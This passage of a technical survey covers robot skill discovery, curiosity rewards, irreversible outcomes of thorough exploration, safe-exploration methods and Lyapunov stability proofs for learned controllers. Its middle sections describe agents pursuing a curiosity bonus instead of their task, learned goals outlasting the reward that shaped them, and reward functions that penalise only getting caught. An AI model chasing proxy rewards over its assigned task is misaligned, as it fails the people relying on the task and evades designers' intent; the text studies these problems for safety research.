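where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label. Early on, any visible difference between the labels pays. With eight equally likely labels, the reward reaches its maximum of about 2.08 once $q$ always guesses correctly, and it stays there. From then on the robot is paid for repeating its eight behaviours, and nothing encourages it to invent a ninth. The eight may also be dull, since standing in eight slightly different places can be enough to earn the maximum.

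### Curiosity on legged robots

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) ran skill discovery directly on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, using five hours of data. They define a skill as the average of some features of the robot's behaviour. If the features record which feet are on the ground, the skill (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) describes a limp in which the left feet are on the ground 80 per cent of the time and the right feet 30 per cent. In the main experiment, a network learned the features by compressing the robot's posture into two numbers.

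The URSA method stores 4,096 examples of what the robot has done. When a new example arrives, URSA discards the one that lies closest to another, so the collection spreads out over everything the robot can reach. The policy receives a requested skill as input and maximises its return while keeping its average features close to the request. The return came from moving forward stably, and the designers marked by hand which states counted as safe. "Unsupervised" therefore describes only how the robot found its range of skills, since people chose what it was rewarded for.

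In simulation, URSA's gaits covered about four times as many joint postures as those of two comparison methods, one of which converged on a single gait. Grillotti and colleagues then disabled joints and whole legs. URSA did best in 5 of 9 damage scenarios in simulation and in 3 of 5 on the real robot, though they ran each real scenario only twice. When entire legs failed in simulation, a method that kept eight nearly optimal gaits did better than URSA, so a diverse collection of skills seems to help most when the damage is moderate.

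Skill discovery can also help a robot learn to solve a task. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) combines a reward for diverse skills with a task reward in simulation and adjusts the balance between them during training. After 5,000 more training steps with sensor noise and randomised physics, a real A1 robot leapt over a 46 cm gap, climbed a 25 cm platform and crawled under an obstacle 27 cm high. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) also reports skills that transferred from simulation to a physical quadruped, and proposes reducing the reliance on expert knowledge next.

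A robot can also learn without a reward from designers by practising how to reach goals on command. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) trained simulated agents from scratch to maximise the likelihood of reaching a given goal. Most reinforcement learning uses networks of about two to five layers. Using up to 1,024 layers improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50 on locomotion and manipulation tasks, and also changed the kind of behaviour the agents learned.

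When a method takes a skill or a goal as input, it is harder to say what the robot is trying to do. With URSA, a single network makes the robot limp or trot depending on the skill requested, so its learned goal depends on that input. To predict what the robot will do, we also need to know what selects the input.

### What remains beside a task reward

Suppose that training maximises the sum of the task reward and an intrinsic bonus, and that the bonus lies between 0 and $b$ at every step. The best policy for the sum can then lose at most

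$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

of the task return, because this is the most that the bonus could ever add up to. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the loss below 0.001 requires a bonus of at most 0.00001 everywhere. A count bonus with $\beta = 0.1$ gets that small after 100 million visits to every state. An information bonus with the same weight takes about 5,000 observations if every part of the environment is as simple as the noisy bit. Both leave the task as the only goal in the limit, but only one of them gets there within a plausible training run.

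A curiosity bonus that persists can lead a robot to pursue the bonus instead of its task. *Goal Hijacking*, an essay on a personal website, considers a task whose only reward arrives at a goal state that ends the episode. With the same setup in the cup example, delivery at step 10 is worth about 0.90. If engineers add a bonus for prediction error with a weight of 0.1, watching the noisy screen is worth $0.1 \times 25 = 2.5$. Delivering the cup would end that bonus, so the best policy is never to deliver it. Delivery would be the better choice only if the weight were below about 0.036.

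Engineers therefore try to control the weight during training. Sukhija and colleagues compare several methods in simulation. Two of their baselines reward only curiosity during the first quarter of training and only the task afterwards. A third adds a fixed intrinsic reward throughout, and a fourth adjusts the weight automatically. Their method, MaxInfoRL, raises the weight on information gain when the policy explores less than a slowly updated copy of itself, and lowers it when the policy explores more.

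Tests of these methods included tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, with an added penalty for large motor commands. With ordinary random exploration, the robot tends to learn to do nothing, because it is penalised for every attempt before it finds the reward. The automatic baseline quickly reduced its curiosity weight to zero and did poorly. MaxInfoRL did best and solved the pendulum task within 10,000 steps. It also outperformed its base algorithm, soft actor-critic, overall on a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, though it took slightly longer to learn to stand, a task that needs little exploration.

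Sukhija and colleagues also prove that MaxInfoRL's updates converge to a policy that is optimal for the task reward plus two bonuses, one for information and one for acting unpredictably. The information bonus fades as the models learn, leaving the task reward and the bonus for unpredictability. The analysis treats the information bonus as a fixed reward, although it changes as data accumulate. They say this simplification works well in practice.

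SENSEI leaves something else behind. Sancaktar and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model that can read images, which of two pictures from the environment was more interesting. They trained a reward function on its answers, so that a simulated robot arm at a desk earned the most at moments such as opening a drawer. The full exploration reward adds a bonus for disagreement, with a larger weight in interesting states:

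$$r_{\text{expl}} = r_{\text{sem}} + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

Once the models make the same predictions everywhere, $r_{\text{dis}}$ is zero and only $r_{\text{sem}}$, the interestingness score, remains. A robot that trained on this reward for long enough would no longer be rewarded for exploring, and would go to whatever scenes GPT-4 had ranked highest. Sancaktar and colleagues use the exploration phase only to gather experience for later tasks, which limits this problem if those tasks provide the reward.

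### Curiosity as a means or as a goal

All of this concerns what the rewards favour, but a trained network may have learned something else, as Turner's argument about reward suggests. A robot trained with a curiosity bonus could have learned to seek information only when it helps with the task, or to seek it for its own sake.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it learns the way brains do, expects that curiosity can become a means to other goals. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, part 3, *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he argues that an agent needs a built-in curiosity drive early in training because it knows too little to tell which information would be useful. Later, engineers can probably switch the drive off. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell would still look for surprises, because it has learned that this works. In a simpler example, the chess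 program AlphaZero is rewarded for winning and learns to protect its queen without a separate reward for doing so.

Byrnes wants researchers to treat such drives as a design problem. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that the reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has a massive influence on what the agent ends up doing, yet a 300-page textbook may spend only a few paragraphs on what it should be. His companion post, *Reward Function Design*, explains that most reward functions depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. A curiosity reward is unusual because it depends on the agent's own model, so two robots that make the same movement can earn different rewards. Byrnes thinks human social instincts also depend on what happens inside the brain, and hopes that rewards of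 this general type could produce an AI that cares about people.

He doesn't think curiosity alone would do so. An AI with an undirected curiosity drive might spend eternity finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in a simple computer program it runs in its head. This is also a problem for the claim that information gain vanishes. The $1/(2n)$ rule holds for a screen with one unknown number behind it, but an environment with an endless supply of learnable patterns could keep providing information gain. Byrnes suggests adding a drive to attend to things like human speech, at least early in training. SENSEI's interestingness score serves a similar purpose.

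A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* objects that no single number looks like a stable target once a very capable system optimises it hard, however clever the formula. The commenter sees the reward function as only one part of the design, alongside pretraining, limits on the environment and tools for inspecting the network. Byrnes's proposal doesn't rely on reward alone, but the objection is a reason to doubt that a better curiosity formula would be enough.

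It may also be harder to switch a drive off than Byrnes's solar-cell example implies. He notes himself that agents which plan ahead usually judge plans by a learned value function, and that this can differ from the reward function in new situations. Take the robot at the noisy screen again, treat its place there as one state, and store its values in a table. It has learned that watching is worth 2.5. Engineers then set the bonus to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each further look multiplies the stored value by

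$$1 - 0.1 \times (1 - 0.99) = 0.999$$

so the robot needs about 1,000 more looks before delivering the cup, at 0.90, seems better. If the engineers freeze the policy before then, it will go on watching a screen that no longer pays. A neural network may unlearn this faster or slower, and in rooms that it never revisits it may not unlearn it at all.

Elon Musk has argued that a curious AI would favour humanity because people are more interesting than an empty planet. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes and disputes this argument, and the formulas for curiosity rewards give it little support. Information gain rewards an agent for learning what it doesn't yet know, so the agent would earn less reward from people as it came to understand them, and it can learn as much from breaking a cup as from carrying it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It,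 rejects the related claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to value novelty. Byrnes's solar-cell example shows why an agent could seek novelty without valuing it.

The robot experiments above measured returns, coverage and agility, so they don't settle whether curiosity became a goal. The comparison in MaxInfoRL comes closest, since some of its agents finished training with a curiosity bonus and others without one, but it reports how well they did the task. In *Specific Machine Curiosity*, Ady (2023) built a family of small test environments called Curiosity Bandits, which let researchers change the curiosity mechanism while keeping the learning algorithm and the environment the same. A test for leftover curiosity would need the same kind of control.

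Such a test for a household robot could use cupboards. Engineers train one robot with a curiosity bonus and another without it until both find hidden cups equally well, then freeze both networks. They then put the cup in plain view beside a cupboard that neither robot has opened. Opening the cupboard takes time and can't help with the task, so this is a distinguishing level for curiosity. If only the robot trained with the bonus opens it, this suggests that the robot still has a goal it learned from the bonus. The engineers should also try a cupboard whose contents the robot has just seen, because a robot that opens that one too is probably acting out of habit rather than interest in what is inside. A robot whose policy has no memory couldn't tell the two cupboards apart if they looked the same from outside.

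## Why thorough exploration leads to irreversible events

A robot can undo some exploratory actions, such as opening a cupboard, but it may never move again after driving over the top of a staircase. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning ignores this difference by assuming an ergodic environment, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. The convergence proof for Q-learning, for example, assumes that the agent repeats every action endlessly, which a robot cannot do if one of the actions destroys it.

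Without the assumption, an agent that is guaranteed to learn to act optimally everywhere will almost certainly destroy itself or lose the ability to.

### Optimal from where it stands

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment can learn to act optimally in it. They considered every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they scale the discounted return so that the best conceivable value is also 1. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments,

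$$V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that happened before step $t$, $V^*$ is the best value still attainable from there, and $V^\pi$ is the value of the agent's own policy. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between $V^*$ and $V^\pi$, averaged over time, goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

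Both definitions measure the gap between $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ from the agent's current state. If the robot lies broken at the bottom of the stairs and no policy can earn any more reward, both values are zero and the robot counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter point this out, and think it unavoidable when an agent has to learn in an environment with traps. Regret measured from the first step would include the reward lost by falling, so asymptotic optimality is the more lenient standard.

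### Why the agent needs randomness

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no policy is strongly optimal in all of these environments. In their example, the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run lowers its value. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so it keeps getting at most 0.5, although a value of at least 0.75 was available.

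*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. This is compatible with the 2011 result because the earlier proof covers only deterministic policies, which return one fixed action for each history, while the new agent chooses at random.

A simple schedule shows why randomness helps. Suppose the agent chooses "down" at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, independently each time, and three in a row unlock the reward. The probability of exploring goes to zero, so the expected loss does too. But the probability of three in a row starting at step $t$ is about $1/t$, and these probabilities add up to infinity. Such runs therefore keep occurring, so there is no last attempt after which the second environment could start to differ.

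This schedule fails if the reward takes four in a row, because the sum of $t^{-4/3}$ is finite. Slower schedules have a similar weakness, since an opportunity may come up so rarely that the agent has almost stopped exploring by then. The 2019 agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), therefore ties exploration to what it still expects to learn. It starts with a probability for every computable environment and updates these by Bayes' rule. At each step it considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, including ones that would have started up to $m-1$ steps ago, and takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

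$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\}$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information that Inq expects to gain from the whole expedition and $\eta$ is a constant. For a ten-step expedition the probability is at most 1 in 1,100 per step, and Inq has to make the same choice ten times in a row to complete it. It never commits in advance, because an agent locked into long expeditions would see its value plummet again and again.

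Inq's initial beliefs have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected gain from every expedition therefore goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Once the expected gain is close to zero, Inq can predict the result of any course of action over a fixed number of steps, so it can pick a nearly optimal one. The proof only works if the horizon doesn't keep growing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the next 459 steps always carry 99 per cent of the weight. Nobody can run Inq in full, because no computable policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment.

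### Happen or become inaccessible

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, for any event $E$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either make $E$ happen or reach a point after which $E$ is inaccessible. The event could be the robot's own destruction, or water spilling on the laptop.

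An event stays accessible if a recognisable type of situation keeps recurring forever and following some fixed plan for $k$ steps from that situation causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for some fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

The theorem also assumes No Heaven, meaning that the agent's value in the real environment doesn't approach the maximum of 1. A robot that delivers a cup every ten steps, earning 1 per delivery and 0 otherwise, has a value of about 0.1, so it meets the assumption. A balancing robot that earns 1 for every step it stays upright might not, because its value could approach 1. Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents explore just as thoroughly when the assumption fails.

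The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the robot keeps returning to the top of the stairs but only ever drives forward there three times. Now imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the robot drives forward there a fourth time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The robot never makes a fourth attempt, so it observes the same things in both environments. In the second, a value of 1 is available at every visit after the third attempt, but by the No Heaven assumption the robot's own value stays below that, so the gap between the two values never closes. A strongly optimal agent has to close this gap in every environment that a program could simulate, including the second one, so the robot is not strongly optimal. The same argument works for any other finite number of attempts.

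The argument extends to plans with several steps by adding one step at a time. If the robot carries out the first step infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from completing the first two, so the same argument applies to the second step.

If the robot is sure to keep trying the plan forever, and driving forward breaks the robot with a probability of at least 0.2 each time, its chance of surviving 20 attempts is at most $0.8^{20}$, or about 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result that covers only situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

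The robot can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, and they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. How much ability a robot must lose depends on the robot and the event. A gate across the stairs makes the fall inaccessible to a delivery robot and barely limits what else it can do, as long as the robot has no way to open the gate. Engineers would need a similar safeguard for every irreversible event they care about, including those they haven't thought of.

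### What changes for real robots

The theorem puts no bound on how long an irreversible event takes to occur, so an event that is certain in the limit can be irrelevant to a robot that lasts ten years. Under the $t^{-1/3}$ schedule, with a dangerous plan that takes three steps, a robot that spends all its time at the top of the stairs would make about 20 attempts in its first 485 million steps, or 112 days at 50 commands per second. If it is there for only one step in a thousand, the first attempt would take a number of steps with more than 400 digits.

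Ordinary training can be more dangerous than this schedule, because engineers often keep random exploration at a constant level. A robot that picks one of three commands at random 5 per cent of the time will produce any particular sequence of three commands by chance about once in 216,000 opportunities. If it spends one step in a thousand at the stairs, this will happen there about once every 50 days, whether or not the robot acts optimally anywhere.

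Real robots differ from the theorem's agent in other ways, which weaken the conclusion to different degrees. Most importantly, no engineer promises optimal behaviour in every computable environment. The proof relies on the agent considering it possible that the fourth fall brings endless reward. If the designers rule out such environments, the agent doesn't need to test for them. But ruling out only these is not enough to keep it off the stairs. An agent that must become optimal in every finite environment of the ordinary textbook kind still has to try the stairs at least once, because in some of those environments the best place is at the bottom.

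Exploration does no harm while training stays in a simulator. A reset undoes each fall, so the environment is effectively ergodic. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. If engineers then freeze the network, the robot stops exploring and the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the robot also has no guarantee of adapting to a new building. The danger returns when a robot keeps learning on real hardware, or when the real world contains a hazard that the simulator lacked.

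The proof that Inq is asymptotically optimal works for any initial beliefs that give every environment some probability, however small. So a robot like Inq that starts out almost certain that stairs are fatal would still have to try them eventually. Prior knowledge protects the robot only if it is allowed to decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk, and an agent that decides this may give up asymptotic optimality.

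AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs about all computable environments, can stop exploring too early. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the date never comes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is only 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to stop trying. If the date is step 150, the agent never gets the higher reward.

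### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead, it sometimes hands control to a mentor, such as a human operator or an older controller that engineers already trust. It is more likely to do this when the expected information gain is higher, much as in Inq, except that Mentee also learns what the mentor tends to do. The rest of the time, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs.

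The probability that Mentee asks the mentor provably goes to zero, and in the limit Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. The proofs require a bounded horizon, a computable environment and a mentor whose policy is among the candidates Mentee considers. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but someone has to trust it not to do anything disastrous.

The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, so an agent that enters ten unknown cells has only about an 11 per cent chance of missing every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, Inq and two weakly optimal agents. Inq and the weakly optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 7 per cent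 of steps. A mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, so the main result is that Mentee learned the task without testing the traps.

Mentee's guarantee still doesn't ensure safety. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could destroy itself while exploiting, if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The theorem about its value would still hold, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from the same point in the history, and the mentor would do no better once Mentee is in a trap.

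A stricter rule lets the agent take an action only where the mentor has already taken it. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy proved that such an agent has finite regret if the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. The result requires a fully observable environment with finitely many states, which a robot with cameras doesn't have.

### Growing a safe set

A robot can also explore by itself if it starts with behaviour known to be safe and expands from there. Methods based on safe Bayesian optimization keep a set of policies certified as safe, try policies from that set, and use the data to certify more.

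Suppose a delivery robot's expected collision cost must not exceed 0.5 per trip. Its engineers know that the cost at 1 metre per second is at most 0.2, and they assume that it changes by at most 0.1 for every 0.1 metres per second. They can then certify speeds up to 1.3. If trips at 1.3 show that the cost there is at most 0.3, they can certify speeds up to 1.5. The method fails if the cost changes faster than they assumed, for example because the wheels suddenly lose their grip at 1.4. If speeds between 1.6 and 2 are dangerous while 2.2 is safe and better for the task, the robot may never reach 2.2, because its certified steps are too small to skip the dangerous speeds.

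These methods have worked on real machines, but according to *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), they are limited to policies with few parameters, such as simple feedback controllers. ActSafe learns a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and estimates how uncertain the model is at each point. It first explores for a fixed number of episodes, using this uncertainty as an intrinsic reward that fades as the robot learns. While exploring, it chooses only among policies whose expected cost stays within the limit $d$ under every model that still fits the data. After these episodes, it pursues the task.

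As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within $d$ in every episode, and that the final policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best one in the safe set that the robot could reach from its starting point. ActSafe avoids Inq's fate because it guarantees nothing beyond that set. The proof assumes at least one policy known to be safe at the start, smooth dynamics of bounded complexity, and Gaussian noise. Doubling the length of the episodes also multiplies the number of exploratory episodes in the theorem by at least 64.

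In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, using the type of model that the theory covers, ActSafe incurred no safety costs while learning. Versions that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur them, but earned more reward. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used neural networks instead, and the robot collected 200,000 steps of data before safety counted. At 50 commands per second, that is over an hour in which a real robot could break. Afterwards, ActSafe still violated its limits sometimes, but much less than earlier methods did.

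The limit on expected cost also allows a robot that is "safe in every episode" to break eventually. If breaking the robot has a cost of 1 and $d$ is 0.01, each episode may carry a 1 per cent risk of breaking it. At that risk, the chance of a break is 63 per cent over 100 episodes and approaches certainty as episodes continue, even though every episode meets the limit. Setting $d$ to zero wouldn't solve this within the theory, because Gaussian noise can push the robot into any region of states with some small probability.

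### Fallback policies and sampled worlds

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the safe starting policy as a fallback throughout training. Before each action, their method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if the robot took the action and then switched to the fallback:

$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t, a_t)$$

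If $\Phi$ is below the budget $d$, the robot goes ahead with the action; otherwise the fallback takes over. With a budget of 1, a robot that has used up 0.4 cannot take an action whose discounted estimate is 0.7. Training inside the learned model ends an attempt whenever the fallback would take over, so the robot learns to avoid such situations if it can get more reward by other safe means.

Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's expected cost stays within budget in every episode with high probability. They also prove that its cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average performance during learning approaches the optimum. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy and allows arbitrarily poor performance before that. But SOOPER's guarantees require a strong assumption about the fallback. From every state, the fallback's expected future cost must be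 no higher than that of the best safe policy.

In a test of the method, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a spot behind three tyres. The fallback came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the fallback and, on average, stayed within its safety budget throughout. This is better evidence for robotics than any gridworld experiment, although hitting a tyre is usually not irreversible, because a small car can drive on afterwards.

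The worst case over all plausible models is too hard to compute, so ActSafe and SOOPER approximate it in practice. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw $M$ random models and require the policy to respect a tightened cost limit in each of them. The idea is that at least one sample will be close to the truth. For this to hold with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough that

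$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \phi)}\right)}$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities that describe the state, $B$ bounds how far the real dynamics can be from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $B = 2$, $\phi = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a system with four quantities needs about 750,000 samples and one with twelve needs about $2 \times 10^{16}$. Vignola and colleagues concede that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, including on real hardware. A robot that relies on the smaller number has experimental support for its safety, but not the proof.

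They also require each policy to collect a minimum amount of information while the model is still uncertain, instead of adding a curiosity bonus to the reward. The robot pursues its task whenever doing so is informative enough, and explores only when it isn't. This avoids having to tune the bonus's weight against the task reward.

All three methods divide learning into episodes, with a reset after each one. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single continuous run without resets as an open problem, and also list adding constraints that keep the robot out of particular states with high probability. A household robot that cannot recover from a fall down the stairs needs solutions to both.

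## Proving that a learned controller stays stable and safe

Once engineers stop updating a policy's network, the policy and physics determine where each starting state leads. Engineers can sometimes prove the outcome for infinitely many starting states at once.

A robot running a fixed policy may settle at an equilibrium, a state it stays in once it gets there, such as standing upright. It may also settle into a limit cycle, a repeating motion such as a gait, or diverge, for example by falling over. Engineers can treat a gait as an equilibrium by looking at the robot only once per stride, when the same foot lands. But most proofs about neural network controllers concern simpler equilibria, such as a drone hovering in place.

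### How far a robot can lean and still recover

Take the robot whose lean grows by 20 per cent per step, and suppose its motor has limited strength. If $x$ is the lean now and $x'$ the lean at the next step, then

$$x' = 1.2x + u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1$$

At a lean of 5, the strongest push only keeps the robot at 5. From 5.1, the same push leaves it at 5.12, and after 21 steps at full strength it is at 9.6. From 4.9, the push brings it to 4.88, then it recovers faster with each step and can be upright after 22. So no policy can recover from a lean above 5, and the largest possible region of attraction is between −5 and 5.

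Now suppose that training produced a network whose output never exceeds 0.4, perhaps because it was trained only on small leans. This robot recovers only from leans below 2, even though its motor is strong enough to recover from any lean below 5. At a lean of 3, it falls because the learned policy never uses the motor's full strength.

### Lyapunov functions

Nobody can simulate every starting state. Lyapunov's method, from 1892, replaces the question of where the robot ends up with a check on a single step. A Lyapunov function $V$ gives every state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If

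$$V(x') < V(x)$$

for every state with $V(x) \le c$, apart from the target itself, then all of those states belong to the region of attraction.

The robot cannot leave this set, because $V$ starts at or below $c$ and only falls. $V$ also cannot level off above zero. If it did, there would be a smallest drop per step among the states at or above that level, and repeating that drop would eventually push $V$ below it. This argument requires $V$ and the robot's motion to be continuous and the set to be closed and bounded.

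For the leaning robot, let the policy be $u = -x$, limited to between −1 and 1, and let $V$ be the size of the lean. When the lean is below 1, each step removes four fifths of it. Above 1, each step reduces it by $1 - 0.2x$, which is positive until the lean reaches 5, so any $c$ below 5 works. If the network's output is limited to 0.4 in either direction, the same check fails once the lean reaches 2.

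Finding a suitable $V$ proves that the robot is stable on that set, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is unstable, because engineers may have tried the wrong functions.

### Checking every state

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, checked the condition on a grid and used a safety margin to cover the gaps. In the leaning example, a small change in the lean changes the drop in $V$ by at most 2.2 times as much. If every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, a drop of more than 0.022 at every grid point proves that $V$ also falls in between. This certifies leans up to 4.89 instead of 5. The check fails within about 0.03 of the target, where the drop is too small, so it proves only that the robot gets close to upright. Many later proofs leave out a small area around the target for similar reasons.

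Berkenkamp and colleagues used this method to train a network with two layers of 32 neurons to balance a simulated pendulum. They began with a policy that worked near the upright position and improved their model of the physics with data from inside the certified region. After 50 data points the region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen. However, they used narrower uncertainty bounds than the theorem requires, chosen to hold for each state separately rather than for all states at once.

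The pendulum's state has only two numbers, an angle and a speed. A grid this fine needs 500 points to cover angles from −5 to 5, and a state with six numbers at 500 points each would need about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ points.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) replaced the fixed function with a second neural network and trained it together with the controller. Training alternates between a learner, which adjusts both networks, and a falsifier, which looks for states that violate the conditions. If the falsifier can search exhaustively and finds nothing, the controller is provably stable. *PolarNet* (2026) still describes joint training as the common scheme in this field.

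Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, made the search much cheaper. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They build $V$ so that it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever its weights are.
2. A program starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the controller and $V$ until the violations at the collected states disappear. An extra term favours a large region, since otherwise a region of almost no size would pass.
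4. Once the search finds nothing more, a formal verifier checks the whole box $B$ of states that interest the engineers.

The verifier has to prove that every state $x$ in $B$ satisfies

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(x') \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and }\ x' \in B\big)$$

where $\rho$ marks the edge of the certified region and $\kappa$ is the minimum share of $V$ that each step must remove. The robot must also stay in $B$, because nobody has checked what happens outside.

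Earlier methods required the whole level set of $V$ to fit inside the box. Yang and colleagues give an example in which every step shrinks the state by 10 per cent and $V$ is the squared distance to the target. The robot converges from anywhere in a square box, but the earlier methods certify only the largest circle that fits inside it, which covers 79 per cent of the square's area. The loss grows with the number of dimensions, and in eight dimensions the ball fills only 1.6 per cent of the box.

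### How the verifier covers a whole box

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds that hold for all states in a box. If the leaning robot starts with a lean between 3 and 4 and the policy pushes with full strength, the next lean is between 2.6 and 3.8. These bounds alone don't prove that the lean drops, because 3.8 is more than 3, so the verifier splits the box and computes bounds for each part. For leans between 3 and 4, boxes narrower than 0.2 are enough. Near a lean of 4.8, they have to be narrower than about 0.03.

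α,β-CROWN reduces the splitting by using linear bounds, which keep track of how the next lean depends on the current one. In a neural network, it encloses each neuron between two straight lines. For example, a common type of neuron outputs its input if this is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs between −1 and 1, its output lies between zero and the line $(z+1)/2$, where $z$ is the input. These errors add up from layer to layer, so larger networks usually need more splitting.

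*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes such bounds in the training objective. Training then favours controllers that are easy to verify, and the verifier can start from the boxes that training has already split. The table compares its results with those of Yang and colleagues. The volumes depend on the units of the states, so they are comparable only within a row.

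| System | Numbers in the state | Yang and colleagues: volume, verification time | Shi and colleagues: volume, verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 239, 33 seconds | 505, 1.8 seconds |
| Flat quadrotor, state known | 6 | 3.29, 1.1 hours | 54.39, 49 seconds |
| Flat quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.0000000067, 8.9 hours | 0.0000011, 0.8 hours |

A flat quadrotor is a simulated drone that moves only in a vertical plane. In the lidar version, the drone measures six distances and has to estimate its state, so four of the eight numbers describing the system are estimation errors. The verifier examined 2.7 billion boxes to check Shi and colleagues' controller for this system.

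In many dimensions, a large difference in volume can correspond to a much smaller difference in width. A region 164 times larger in eight dimensions is about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The six-dimensional region fills about 1 per cent of the box that Shi and colleagues examined, which corresponds to 46 per cent of the box's width in each direction.

Small regions also make training harder, because random states almost never fall inside them. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report that for a cart balancing a pole, the final region took up less than 1 per cent of the training domain. They use a function that rises to 1 at the true edge of the region of attraction. They pick training states on both sides of the edge using their current estimate of this function, and enlarge the domain as they find starting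 points from which the robot recovers. Their regions were between 5 and 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods.

### Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning

Unlike the controllers in the table, which learned to be stable and verifiable, most robot policies learn to earn reward, and a policy with zero regret can still be unstable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses a robot whose lean doubles at each step unless the motor corrects it, with a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per step. The optimal policy keeps the robot upright only if the discount factor is above 1/3. At 0.3, the optimal policy lets the lean grow by about 8 per cent per step, because it gives too little weight to the later costs of falling.

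The value function that reinforcement learning produces is a natural candidate for $V$, but it may rise along the way even when the policy works. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, has to swing away from the upright position to build up speed. Long and colleagues therefore require only that a weighted average of $V$ over the next $M$ steps is lower than its current value:

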